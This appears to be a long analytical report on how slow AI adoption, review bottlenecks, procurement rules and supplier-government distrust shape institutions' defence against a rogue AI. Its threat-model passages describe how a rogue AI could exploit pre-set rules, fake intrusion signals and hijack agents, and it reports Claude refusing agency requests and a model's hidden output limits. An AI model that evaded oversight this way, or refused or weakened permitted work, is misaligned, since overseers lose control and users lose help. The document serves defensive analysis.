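In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to ignore the AI only if they are good at the task. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference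 on average.

The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and AI hurt performance when the task was to choose between fixed options. It seemed to help when the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture, but there were too few of these results to be sure. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI beforehand, too few to settle whether this works better.

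These experiments used AI systems far weaker than those of 2026, and their results varied enormously. But if the proposed explanation is right, better models will make the problem worse. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will make decisions less accurate on more of them.

Newer studies suggest that people still notice things AI misses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but matched only 46 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms. AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same point as each other 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for human reviewers. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI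 therefore changed the variety of criticism very little, but replacing the whole panel reduced it a good deal.

People who received AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, had similar views. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. These are opinions rather than measurements of accuracy, and some authors may have judged the reviews harshly because they disliked what the AI wrote about their work.

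A person who makes an AI tool slightly less accurate on ordinary cases may still be worth keeping involved if the tool might be disloyal. Experiments with an honest AI can't measure this benefit, because there is no dishonesty to catch. But the person has to be able to catch it, and someone who can't tell when an AI has misjudged a hotel review may not do much better when the AI is lying.

### Review as the bottleneck in software

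Software companies show what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job and people still do the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers examined records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they are added. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

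By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The study's more cautious estimate of the increase associated with AI use is 1.46 times, and even that is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

The company mostly closed this gap by moving review to AI, though each reviewer also handled about twice as many pull requests. In terms of the formula, the company got past the limit by cutting the human share. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews also became thinner, with the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment falling from about 39 to 21 per cent.

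This seems to have done no obvious harm. Each developer undid more changes than before, but the share of changes undone didn't rise. However, this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed, which are what an intruder looks for. He and his colleagues accept that they can't rule out hidden defects or other harm to quality.

They also found that adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance. This is discouraging for institutions that depend on old software. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so most other companies would probably gain less.

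Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and finished only 30 per cent more releases. A release may contain more than it used to, so the 30 per cent figure could understate the gain.

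Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort at that stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort needed to review and release it. If people's effort at the next stage stays fixed, even unlimited code raises that stage's output only by a factor of

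(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially grows when it receives 1 per cent more code. If θ is 0.5, the factor is about 1.26, so an infinite supply of code produces 26 per cent more at the next stage. Real developers would do better than this, because they could spend less time writing and more time reviewing.

Another bottleneck was outside the companies. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not. Defenders have the same problem when nobody installs their security fixes.

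A rogue AI that writes software to attack others would also have to test it, but it would not need a colleague to approve it or a customer to want it. If it had ten targets, it could accept a program that fails nine times out of ten, a failure rate no hospital could accept in the software that runs its wards.

### Rules in place of approvals

Removing people from the process altogether would also remove their authority, accountability and local knowledge. An AI may work out that a power company should disconnect part of its network, but an engineer with the right to give the order has to give it, unless the company has delegated that right. A rogue AI would have to steal or fake such authority. If the disconnection blacks out a town for no reason, somebody has to answer for it, and people who know they will be held responsible tend to take care. In a hospital, a nurse may know that the strange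 network traffic every Tuesday night comes from a scanner sending its weekly backup, even though nobody wrote this down.

None of this requires a person to approve every step. The nurse can tell the security team about the scanner once. The engineer can decide days ahead which lines an AI may disconnect, and whoever signs the rule can answer for what the AI does under it. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend that software companies decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, then keep track of the code that people no longer check.

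Letting the AI make some decisions under rules set in advance can speed up work considerably. Suppose people do a tenth of the work, all of it decisions, and the AI does the rest 50 times faster than people would. The whole job is then about 8.5 times faster than if people did all of it. If the rules let the AI take over four-fifths of the human decisions, also at 50 times the speed, the human share falls to 2 per cent and the job is about 25 times faster.

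Rules work best when people can foresee the situation, notice a mistake quickly and undo it. A hospital could let its AI disconnect any office laptop that shows signs of an intruder, because a technician can reconnect it in the morning and the worst result is an inconvenienced employee. The hospital should be much more cautious about letting the AI shut down the system that tells nurses which drugs to give. For cases in between, the AI could act at once, ask a person to confirm within the hour, and reverse the action if nobody does. This would suit blocking an email account better than deleting one, because a block is easier to reverse.

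A clever attacker could wait until three in the morning on a public holiday and then attack the systems that the hospital's AI still needs permission to act on. It could also fake signs of an intruder on every laptop so that the AI, following its rules, disconnects the hospital's own staff. The hospital could limit the AI to 20 disconnections an hour without approval, but in a real attack on hundreds of laptops the AI would soon reach that limit, and somebody would have to be awake to raise it.

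## How long do companies and governments take to put new AI to work?

A hospital's rules about what its AI may disconnect have no effect until the AI is in service. Getting it into service takes three stages, which people often confuse.

*Access* means staff can open the tool and have permission and funding to use it. *Use* means they do part of their regular work with it. *Reorganisation* means the institution has changed its jobs, procedures and computer systems to suit what the tool can do.

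Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that searches its software for flaws. It has access when the licence begins, and routine use once a technician runs a search every week. It has reorganised once someone is responsible for repairing the flaws, may take a ward's records offline for an hour to do so, and has told the nurses how to manage in the meantime. The adoption lag ends with routine use, but much of the protection may arrive only with reorganisation, because finding flaws does little to protect the hospital until someone repairs them, and a list of unrepaired flaws could help an intruder.

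### Steamships and electric factories

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. The average includes very poor countries and older technologies such as steamships, so it is a poor guide to how soon a London bank will adopt new AI.

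Electricity is a more useful case because factories had access to it long before they gained much from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this history, drawing on work by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners had a reason to hold back, since electrification did not make their existing factories much more efficient. The gains came when owners rearranged factories around production lines, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained people.

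### What counts as using AI?

In early May 2026, 19.8 per cent of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that opened the same week, found that 89 per cent of respondents' organisations regularly used AI, which conflicts with the Census figure less than it seems to.

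The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 per cent of the total but employ 56.2 per cent of workers. In the Census figures, 37 per cent of these large firms used AI, compared with less than 20 per cent of firms with fewer than five employees. McKinsey's sample leans towards large organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36 per cent of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

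Allen compares the Census figures with two other surveys. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers report whether they use generative AI in their jobs, and in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives report whether their firm uses AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse about 117,000 businesses' answers to a longer set of Census questions. The table shows how much estimates of AI use depend on what the researchers count.

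| Survey and date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census, May 2026 | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8 per cent |
| Census, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, but weighting each firm by its number of employees | 32 per cent |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41 per cent |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12 per cent |
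| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | 78 per cent |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89 per cent |

Changes in survey questions also make trends hard to read. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The Bureau now asks about "any business function". In 2017, McKinsey counted only organisations that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale, but it now includes any that regularly use AI in at least one function.

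The older Census series seemed to be stalling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11 per cent, down one percentage point. Under the new question, the unweighted share of firms using AI rose from 17.7 per cent in January 2026 to 21.7 per cent in July, according to an analysis by the office company WeWork in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. If the share kept rising by four points every six months, half of American firms would be using AI in about three and a half years, and nine-tenths in about eight and a half. This projection is a straight line through only two points, and only around 10 per cent of businesses answered the longer Census survey, but it suggests that widespread adoption will take years rather than months.

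Even these figures are weak evidence of how an institution would cope with a rogue AI. The surveys count a firm that uses a three-year-old chatbot the same as one that uses the newest agent, so none of them measures adoption lag directly. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 41 per cent use it in their computer departments, where most of the defence against an intruder would happen. If 18 per cent of all firms use AI, then about 7 per cent use it in their computer departments, including any that used it there only once, for something unrelated to security.

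### Fewer firms reorganise

McKinsey's results are more useful for separating use from reorganisation. Among organisations that use AI, 44 per cent had begun to scale it across the enterprise, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Tinkoff and colleagues also asked whether organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI. Only 6 per cent of respondents were "high performers", meaning that they credited AI with significant value and at least 5 per cent of their operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of this group had redesigned their work, compared with about a quarter of the others.

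Thirty-seven per cent of respondents credited AI with some operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes an earlier survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It reports that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent said it had not affected their productivity in the previous three years. The executives who answered used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28 per cent of them never used it.

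Small businesses can adopt AI quickly but take longer to integrate it fully. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had taken part in its programme for small businesses, 86 per cent used AI in August 2026, up from 56 per cent in 2024. But The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who joined a bank's business course are probably keener than most owners, so both figures may be higher than for small businesses as a whole.

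Agents are spreading fastest in large companies. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22 per cent. This is a problem for cyber defence, because an intruder can often reach a large company's network through a small supplier.

### A federal purchase from start to finish

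Governments have to take extra steps. Suppose a US federal department wants to spend $5 million a year on an AI tool that searches the department's software for flaws.

Getting the money can take longest. The federal budget process begins about 18 months before the financial year starts, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), so in spring 2025 officials had to guess which AI their department would want in the year starting in October 2026. A department that already has suitable money can skip this wait. Departments can also apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, but they must write detailed plans covering several years and usually have to repay the money.

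Even when the Pentagon has money for AI, its budget rules can hold up the purchase. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* explains that the Pentagon must label each expense as research, procurement or maintenance, but a supplier that keeps improving its AI while customers use it is doing all three at once. The institute, which is close to the Trump administration, says this mismatch routinely delays software purchases by months and sometimes ends them.

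*Solicitation and award* come next. The department publishes a request for offers, compares the offers it receives and signs a contract. In the 2022 financial year, the median time from request to contract at the Defense Department was 29 days for contracts worth between $250,000 and $50 million, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For contracts of $50 million or more, it was 255 days, up from 185 in 2019. An analyst told Federal News Network that the average was 47 days at the Department of Homeland Security and 298 at the foreign aid agency USAID. None of these figures includes the time officials spend deciding what to ask for.

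*FedRAMP authorisation* applies if the tool runs on the supplier's computers. FedRAMP is a federal programme that checks the security of these cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat all the work. Authorisations took more than a year on average in 2024, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP.

*Authority to operate* is the department's own decision to accept the remaining risk and let the tool run on its systems. Brookings lists it among the bottlenecks but gives no typical duration. The approval follows a one-time security check, and a major change usually requires another. This works better for software that rarely changes, such as a payroll program, than for an AI tool whose supplier replaces the underlying model twice a year. The department could complete the whole sequence for one version and still have to wait for permission to use the next.

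*Data access and training* are the least well documented stages. In the *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025)*, officials and outside experts said agencies need well-organised data, and people with time to organise it, before AI can do much for them, but they gave no figure for how long organising it takes. How long training takes depends on how many staff need it and whether their managers give them time for it. If the tool served the public and the department wanted users to fill in a feedback form, the form might also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months.

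Some of these stages can happen at the same time.

| Stage | Documented duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | About 18 months before the financial year starts | FedRAMP checks, organising data, basic training |
| Solicitation and award | Median of 29 days at the Defense Department for a contract of this size | FedRAMP checks, organising data |
| FedRAMP | More than a year on average in 2024 | Budget request, solicitation |
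| Authority to operate | No typical figure in the Brookings study | Training, organising data |
| Data access and training | No general figure | Partly alongside every earlier stage |
| Clearance for public feedback forms | Six to nine months | Most other stages |

If the authority to operate takes three months, and connecting the data and finishing training take another two, a department that has to request new money begins routine use after about 18 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 24 months. The year for FedRAMP adds nothing to this total because it passes during the wait for the budget.

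If the department already has the money, FedRAMP is the longest stage and the total is 12 + 3 + 2 = 17 months, with the solicitation taking place during the FedRAMP checks. If FedRAMP took only five weeks, the total would fall to about six months. Faster security checks would therefore save nearly a year in this case, but they would save no time if the department had to wait for the money. The 24 months are counted from when an official prepares a budget request. The frontier model that made the tool possible may have existed for some time by then, which would make the adoption lag longer.

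### Have the reforms worked?

FedRAMP has tried hardest to speed up authorisations. In spring 2025 it launched FedRAMP 20x, a scheme with less paperwork and more automated checks. By July 2025 it had completed 114 authorisations that financial year, more than double the total for the previous one. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) notes that this beat GSA's target of 100. GSA said that authorisation time had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks.

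In its July 2025 update, FedRAMP (2025) describes the five weeks as its typical review time for authorisations that come through an agency. This doesn't seem to include the considerable work that the supplier and the agency have to do before the review starts. Most of the 114 authorisations also came through the older route, since only four services had passed the first 20x pilot by then. The improvement is probably real, but a supplier starting from nothing should not expect to finish in five weeks.

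The new scheme has run late. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) hoped to finish its second pilot by December and make 20x widely available by January 2026, at the low and moderate security levels. FedTech (2026) reported that FedRAMP also aimed to qualify some AI services within two months. FedRAMP granted the first full "Class C" certification under the scheme to the AI company Perplexity on 29 October 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x*, a guide from the compliance company Secureframe (Fitzgerald, 2026). The first full "Class A" certification had come about two months earlier. Services in the pilots had passed before then, but under lighter requirements.

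The most helpful change in FedRAMP 20x may be that suppliers no longer need an agency sponsor. Under the older route, a new AI company had to find a federal customer willing to support an application for a product that customer couldn't yet use. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says that dropping this requirement let in many kinds of service, and that some submissions were excellent and others "terribly confusing". If suppliers can apply before any agency has asked to buy, more of the waiting can happen in parallel.

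The White House budget office also issued memoranda in 2025 that told agencies to adopt AI faster, while keeping their existing chief AI officers and yearly lists of AI uses. The number of listed uses rose sharply that year, although clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the increase. For uses with a high impact on people, agencies must also give details of safeguards: testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85 per cent of such uses already in service.

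GSA negotiates software prices once for all agencies through a purchasing programme called OneGov. This should help small agencies most, because they have few people to negotiate contracts. Early figures show only a small increase in use. Small agencies that reported any AI listed an average of five uses each in 2025, up from four in 2024. OneGov can shorten the time it takes to award a contract, but an agency still has to approve the tool for its own systems, connect its data and train its staff.

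The Defense Department set the most ambitious deadline. Its AI strategy of January 2026 told officials to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. This is a target rather than a result, and it leaves out any months when only the developer has the model. But it addresses the right problem because it applies to each new model, not just the first purchase. The department also needs suppliers it is willing to deal with, and in 2026 it designated Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, a supply chain risk.

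### Large agencies and small ones

American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. Brookings found that these uses were concentrated in large agencies, five of which have accounted for more than half of the total in each of the past three years. Large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) averaged 211 uses each in 2025, while agencies with 1,000 to 14,999 employees averaged 48. The 11 small agencies that reported any uses had 60 in total.

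Large agencies do more kinds of work, so they would list more uses of AI even if they adopted it no faster than small ones. But the gap is growing, with large agencies' share of all listed uses rising from 69 to 76 per cent in a year.

The lists are rough. Some agencies counted ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, and others listed the same tool several times. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, so the lists leave out some of the institutions that would matter most in a conflict with a rogue AI. Of the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 per cent were still in a pilot or had not reached service.

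A lack of staff with AI skills helps explain the delays. Just under 3 per cent of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. An agency might therefore have a working pilot but nobody to turn it into a tool its staff can rely on. Outside contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the uses that reached full service and for which agencies gave details.

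Britain seemed to have a similar gap between trying AI and using it. The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that answered, 37 per cent had put AI into service, while 70 per cent were piloting it or planning to. The survey is old by AI standards, and many of those pilots have probably since finished or been abandoned.

### The case that adoption takes decades

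Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays are normal and will last. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A better AI method has little effect on the world until somebody builds a useful product with it.
2. The product has little effect until people and organisations change how they work.
3. Both steps depend on trying things in the real world, which is slow when mistakes are costly.
4. So AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve very quickly.

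They support the third step with an earlier study of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations had good reasons to be cautious. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

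Self-driving cars are another of their examples. The program AlphaZero learned to beat everyone at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developers had to be careful about where they let the cars drive, and the process took more than two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people are adopting AI unusually fast. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first popular product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But computers were expensive, while chatbots can be free, and many people used them very little. Generative AI accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

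Their case is strong for the whole economy but weaker for a single urgent use, because a bank can give its security team a new AI tool this month without redesigning the bank. Someone can also check a reported software flaw within hours by trying to exploit it on a spare machine, whereas it may take years to find out whether a prediction about a child was right. The software company that moved much of its code review to AI did so within about ten months, so a keen company doesn't need decades to reorganise.

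A water company is more like the factories that switched to electricity. It may have pumps that run on old software, no staff to spare and a regulator that must approve changes. Its security team could adopt AI in a month and still need ten years to replace all the systems in which the AI finds flaws.

### Can AI do the work of adopting itself?

A capable AI agent might be able to redesign an office to make use of AI. It could connect itself to old databases, tidy the data, rewrite outdated programs, fill in the security forms and teach each employee how to use it. With earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, people had to do all the redesign and training themselves. If AI can do most of this work, a transition that used to take decades might take months or years.

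There is some evidence that this has started. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI coding agents could help them build it themselves. This can remove the need for a purchase, including the request for offers and the contract. But fewer than one in five respondents in the public and social sector said the same. The modest rise in finished releases among programmers on GitHub also suggests that making software is only part of putting it to work.

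AI could speed up only part of the federal purchase. Suppose an agent cut the five months for authority to operate, data and training to one month. If the department had to request new money, the total would fall from 24 months to 20, because even if an agent drafted the budget request in a minute, the department would still have to wait for Congress to vote on it. If the department already had the money and FedRAMP took five weeks, the total would fall from about six months to two.

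An agent also can't connect itself to a department's records until someone gives it access, which many officials are reluctant to do. The America First Policy Institute reports that some federal agencies are delaying or abandoning agent projects because they have no clear security rules for them. They have reason to worry, because attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. An agent's skill at installing itself would be very useful to an institution that already trusted it, but would not make an institution trust it any sooner.

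AI could shorten some human delays indirectly. A tool that needs little training is easier to adopt, and a hospital may be more willing to try one that has worked well at ten others. But these effects take time. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the McKinsey survey's contributors, writes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". If she is right, new models will keep arriving faster than institutions can reorganise around them, even if each model makes its own installation easier.

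### Does slow adoption hold back a rogue AI too?

A rogue AI would also have to act in a world full of old machines, paper forms and people who don't want to deal with it. If a factory's equipment takes instructions only from a person at a control panel, an AI can't run it over the internet. Agents are still rare in factories. In McKinsey's survey, 3 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in manufacturing, compared with 12 per cent in IT departments. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will take decades to build their work around AI, then for many years a rogue AI could take over few organisations just by taking over their agents.

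Slow adoption helps protect against some kinds of AI attack. To overpower a civilisation, an AI would need electricity, computer chips, repairs and probably robots, and it would have to get them from people or build its own supply. This is harder when people still do more of the necessary work. People would also have more chances to notice something odd, such as a new company with no visible staff ordering thousands of drones.

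Slow adoption is much weaker protection against an intruder. Hospitals and power companies connected their computers to the internet long ago, and an AI can attack them whether or not their owners use AI. It doesn't need to wait for a budget, a contract or an authority to operate. It can use stolen passwords and pretend to be a person when buying something. Careless organisations would not be hard to find. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 per cent of small business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it.

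The delay could therefore leave an institution poorly defended against intrusion but also harder to take over completely. For example, a hospital with paper records might keep treating patients after an AI shut down its network, but it would have been better off with its own AI protecting the network.

A company can adopt AI early and still be slow where slowness is useful. For example, a company that makes drone parts could use the newest AI to guard its network but insist on visiting every large new customer before it ships anything.

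## How do distrust and restricted access keep the best tools from defenders?

A hospital with the money and paperwork for a good AI tool may still not get it. Its managers may not trust the tool, or the company that makes it may not trust the hospital with it. The government may also fall out with the company and cut off the supply.

### When institutions distrust the tools

Grace calls AI systems "intrinsically untrustworthy" as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a given case. Grace says that a slightly misaligned system does the job a little worse, and that even a well-aligned system is less useful if nobody can verify its alignment, because the user has to allow for the chance that it is misaligned.

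Suppose an AI tool would save a hospital £200,000 a year, but the managers think there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that it will do £20 million of damage. The expected damage is £400,000 a year, so they should turn the tool down, even though it would probably work well. If tests of the same tool convinced them that the chance was only 1 in 500, the expected damage would fall to £40,000 a year and they should buy it.

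The official who approves the tool may be even more cautious. At a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, the expected damage is £100,000 and the hospital would gain on average. But the official keeps none of the savings and could lose their job if the tool goes wrong. If an intruder gets in through a flaw that the tool would have found, people will mostly blame the intruder. The official is therefore safer waiting until other hospitals have approved it.

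Bad experiences with older AI models also delay adoption. In Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that security staff are often sceptical because they had poor results with earlier, less capable models. He thinks demonstrations persuade them better than arguments do. He also blames a lack of clear direction, and recommends that companies name approved suppliers and uses, pay for proper subscriptions and train people. The alliance's briefing for security chiefs adds that optional AI programmes have not overcome cultural resistance. Mogull gives no figures, so this is one analyst's impression, but scepticism based on old models would be fairly easy to correct.

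Confidentiality is harder to fix. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The company admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this has "real costs" with customers. A hospital that used the model to check its software might leave a copy of the code, and perhaps a list of its flaws, on another company's computers for a month. That risk gave careful users a reason not to trust Anthropic.

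A doubtful institution can ban a tool or run a slow pilot. Both delay routine use, but a pilot produces evidence that might lower the managers' estimate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. Under a ban, staff learn nothing about the tool and may have to start from the beginning when the ban ends. The federal AI projects still at the pilot stage are slow, but they give agencies experience to build on.

### When suppliers distrust their users

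An AI that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help an attacker as well as the hospital. Anthropic therefore decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, would use it for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost was not much of an obstacle for the organisations with access.

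Other banks and their regulators had to ask for information. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, requested more details of what Mythos could do. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries and central banks coordinate. Verdict reports that Anthropic agreed to brief leading ministries and central banks on the weaknesses it had found in the financial system's defences. A central bank can use a briefing to warn others, but it still can't scan its own software with the model.

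On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group was short of organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. A water company in the second group therefore waited at least eight weeks longer than Apple, and then had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, which would not be true of a hospital serving a single town. It also said that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 it had accepted were at most about 0.1 per cent of that number.

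A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* watch conversations with Fable 5 and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three kinds of request that they block:

- clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits
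- ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws, which could be for defence
- requests that are probably harmless but carry a small risk, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin"

Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users. If a technician asks Fable 5 to search the hospital's appointment system for flaws, the classifier cannot reliably determine whether the technician works there. After Anthropic changed the safeguards in late June, it sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the technician would still get help, but from a less capable model.

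Fable 5 also had hidden limits that worsened its answers to questions about building powerful AI. Anthropic made these limits visible only after complaints, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The limits applied to AI research, not cyber defence, but a security chief who hears of them might reasonably wonder which other answers a supplier has weakened.

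OpenAI has worked partly through governments. In July it listed cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These partnerships could reach many institutions that no AI company would vet one by one, provided the agencies pass the help on.

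On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger verification programme for security professionals. It has three levels of access, all including the newer Mythos 5.1, and it loosens the classifiers for people who qualify. Capable security teams outside Glasswing had to wait about six months after the first announcement before they could apply through this programme, which added to their adoption lag.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

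Sometimes the supplier is willing to sell and the institution already uses the product, but the two can't agree on who decides how it is used. By its own account, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified US government networks, in June 2024. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, describe how the relationship broke down. During contract talks in early 2026, Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its Claude models: fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

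On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. On 3 March, he issued formal designations under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and won one case and lost the other.

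In California, a judge temporarily blocked the first designation and the president's order on 26 March. On 27 August she struck the designation down permanently, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to the government's evidence, researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had warned that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority also held that the law allowed the designation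 even if Anthropic had no bad intentions.

The fear is reasonable for any defender, because a security team fighting an intruder can't stop to negotiate with its supplier. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The Pentagon could also have kept a second supplier ready. A general exclusion removes Claude even from work unrelated to Anthropic's two exceptions, such as searching military software for flaws.

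The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe the dispute differently. In a television interview on 20 November, partly reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Michael also said that the company was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities".

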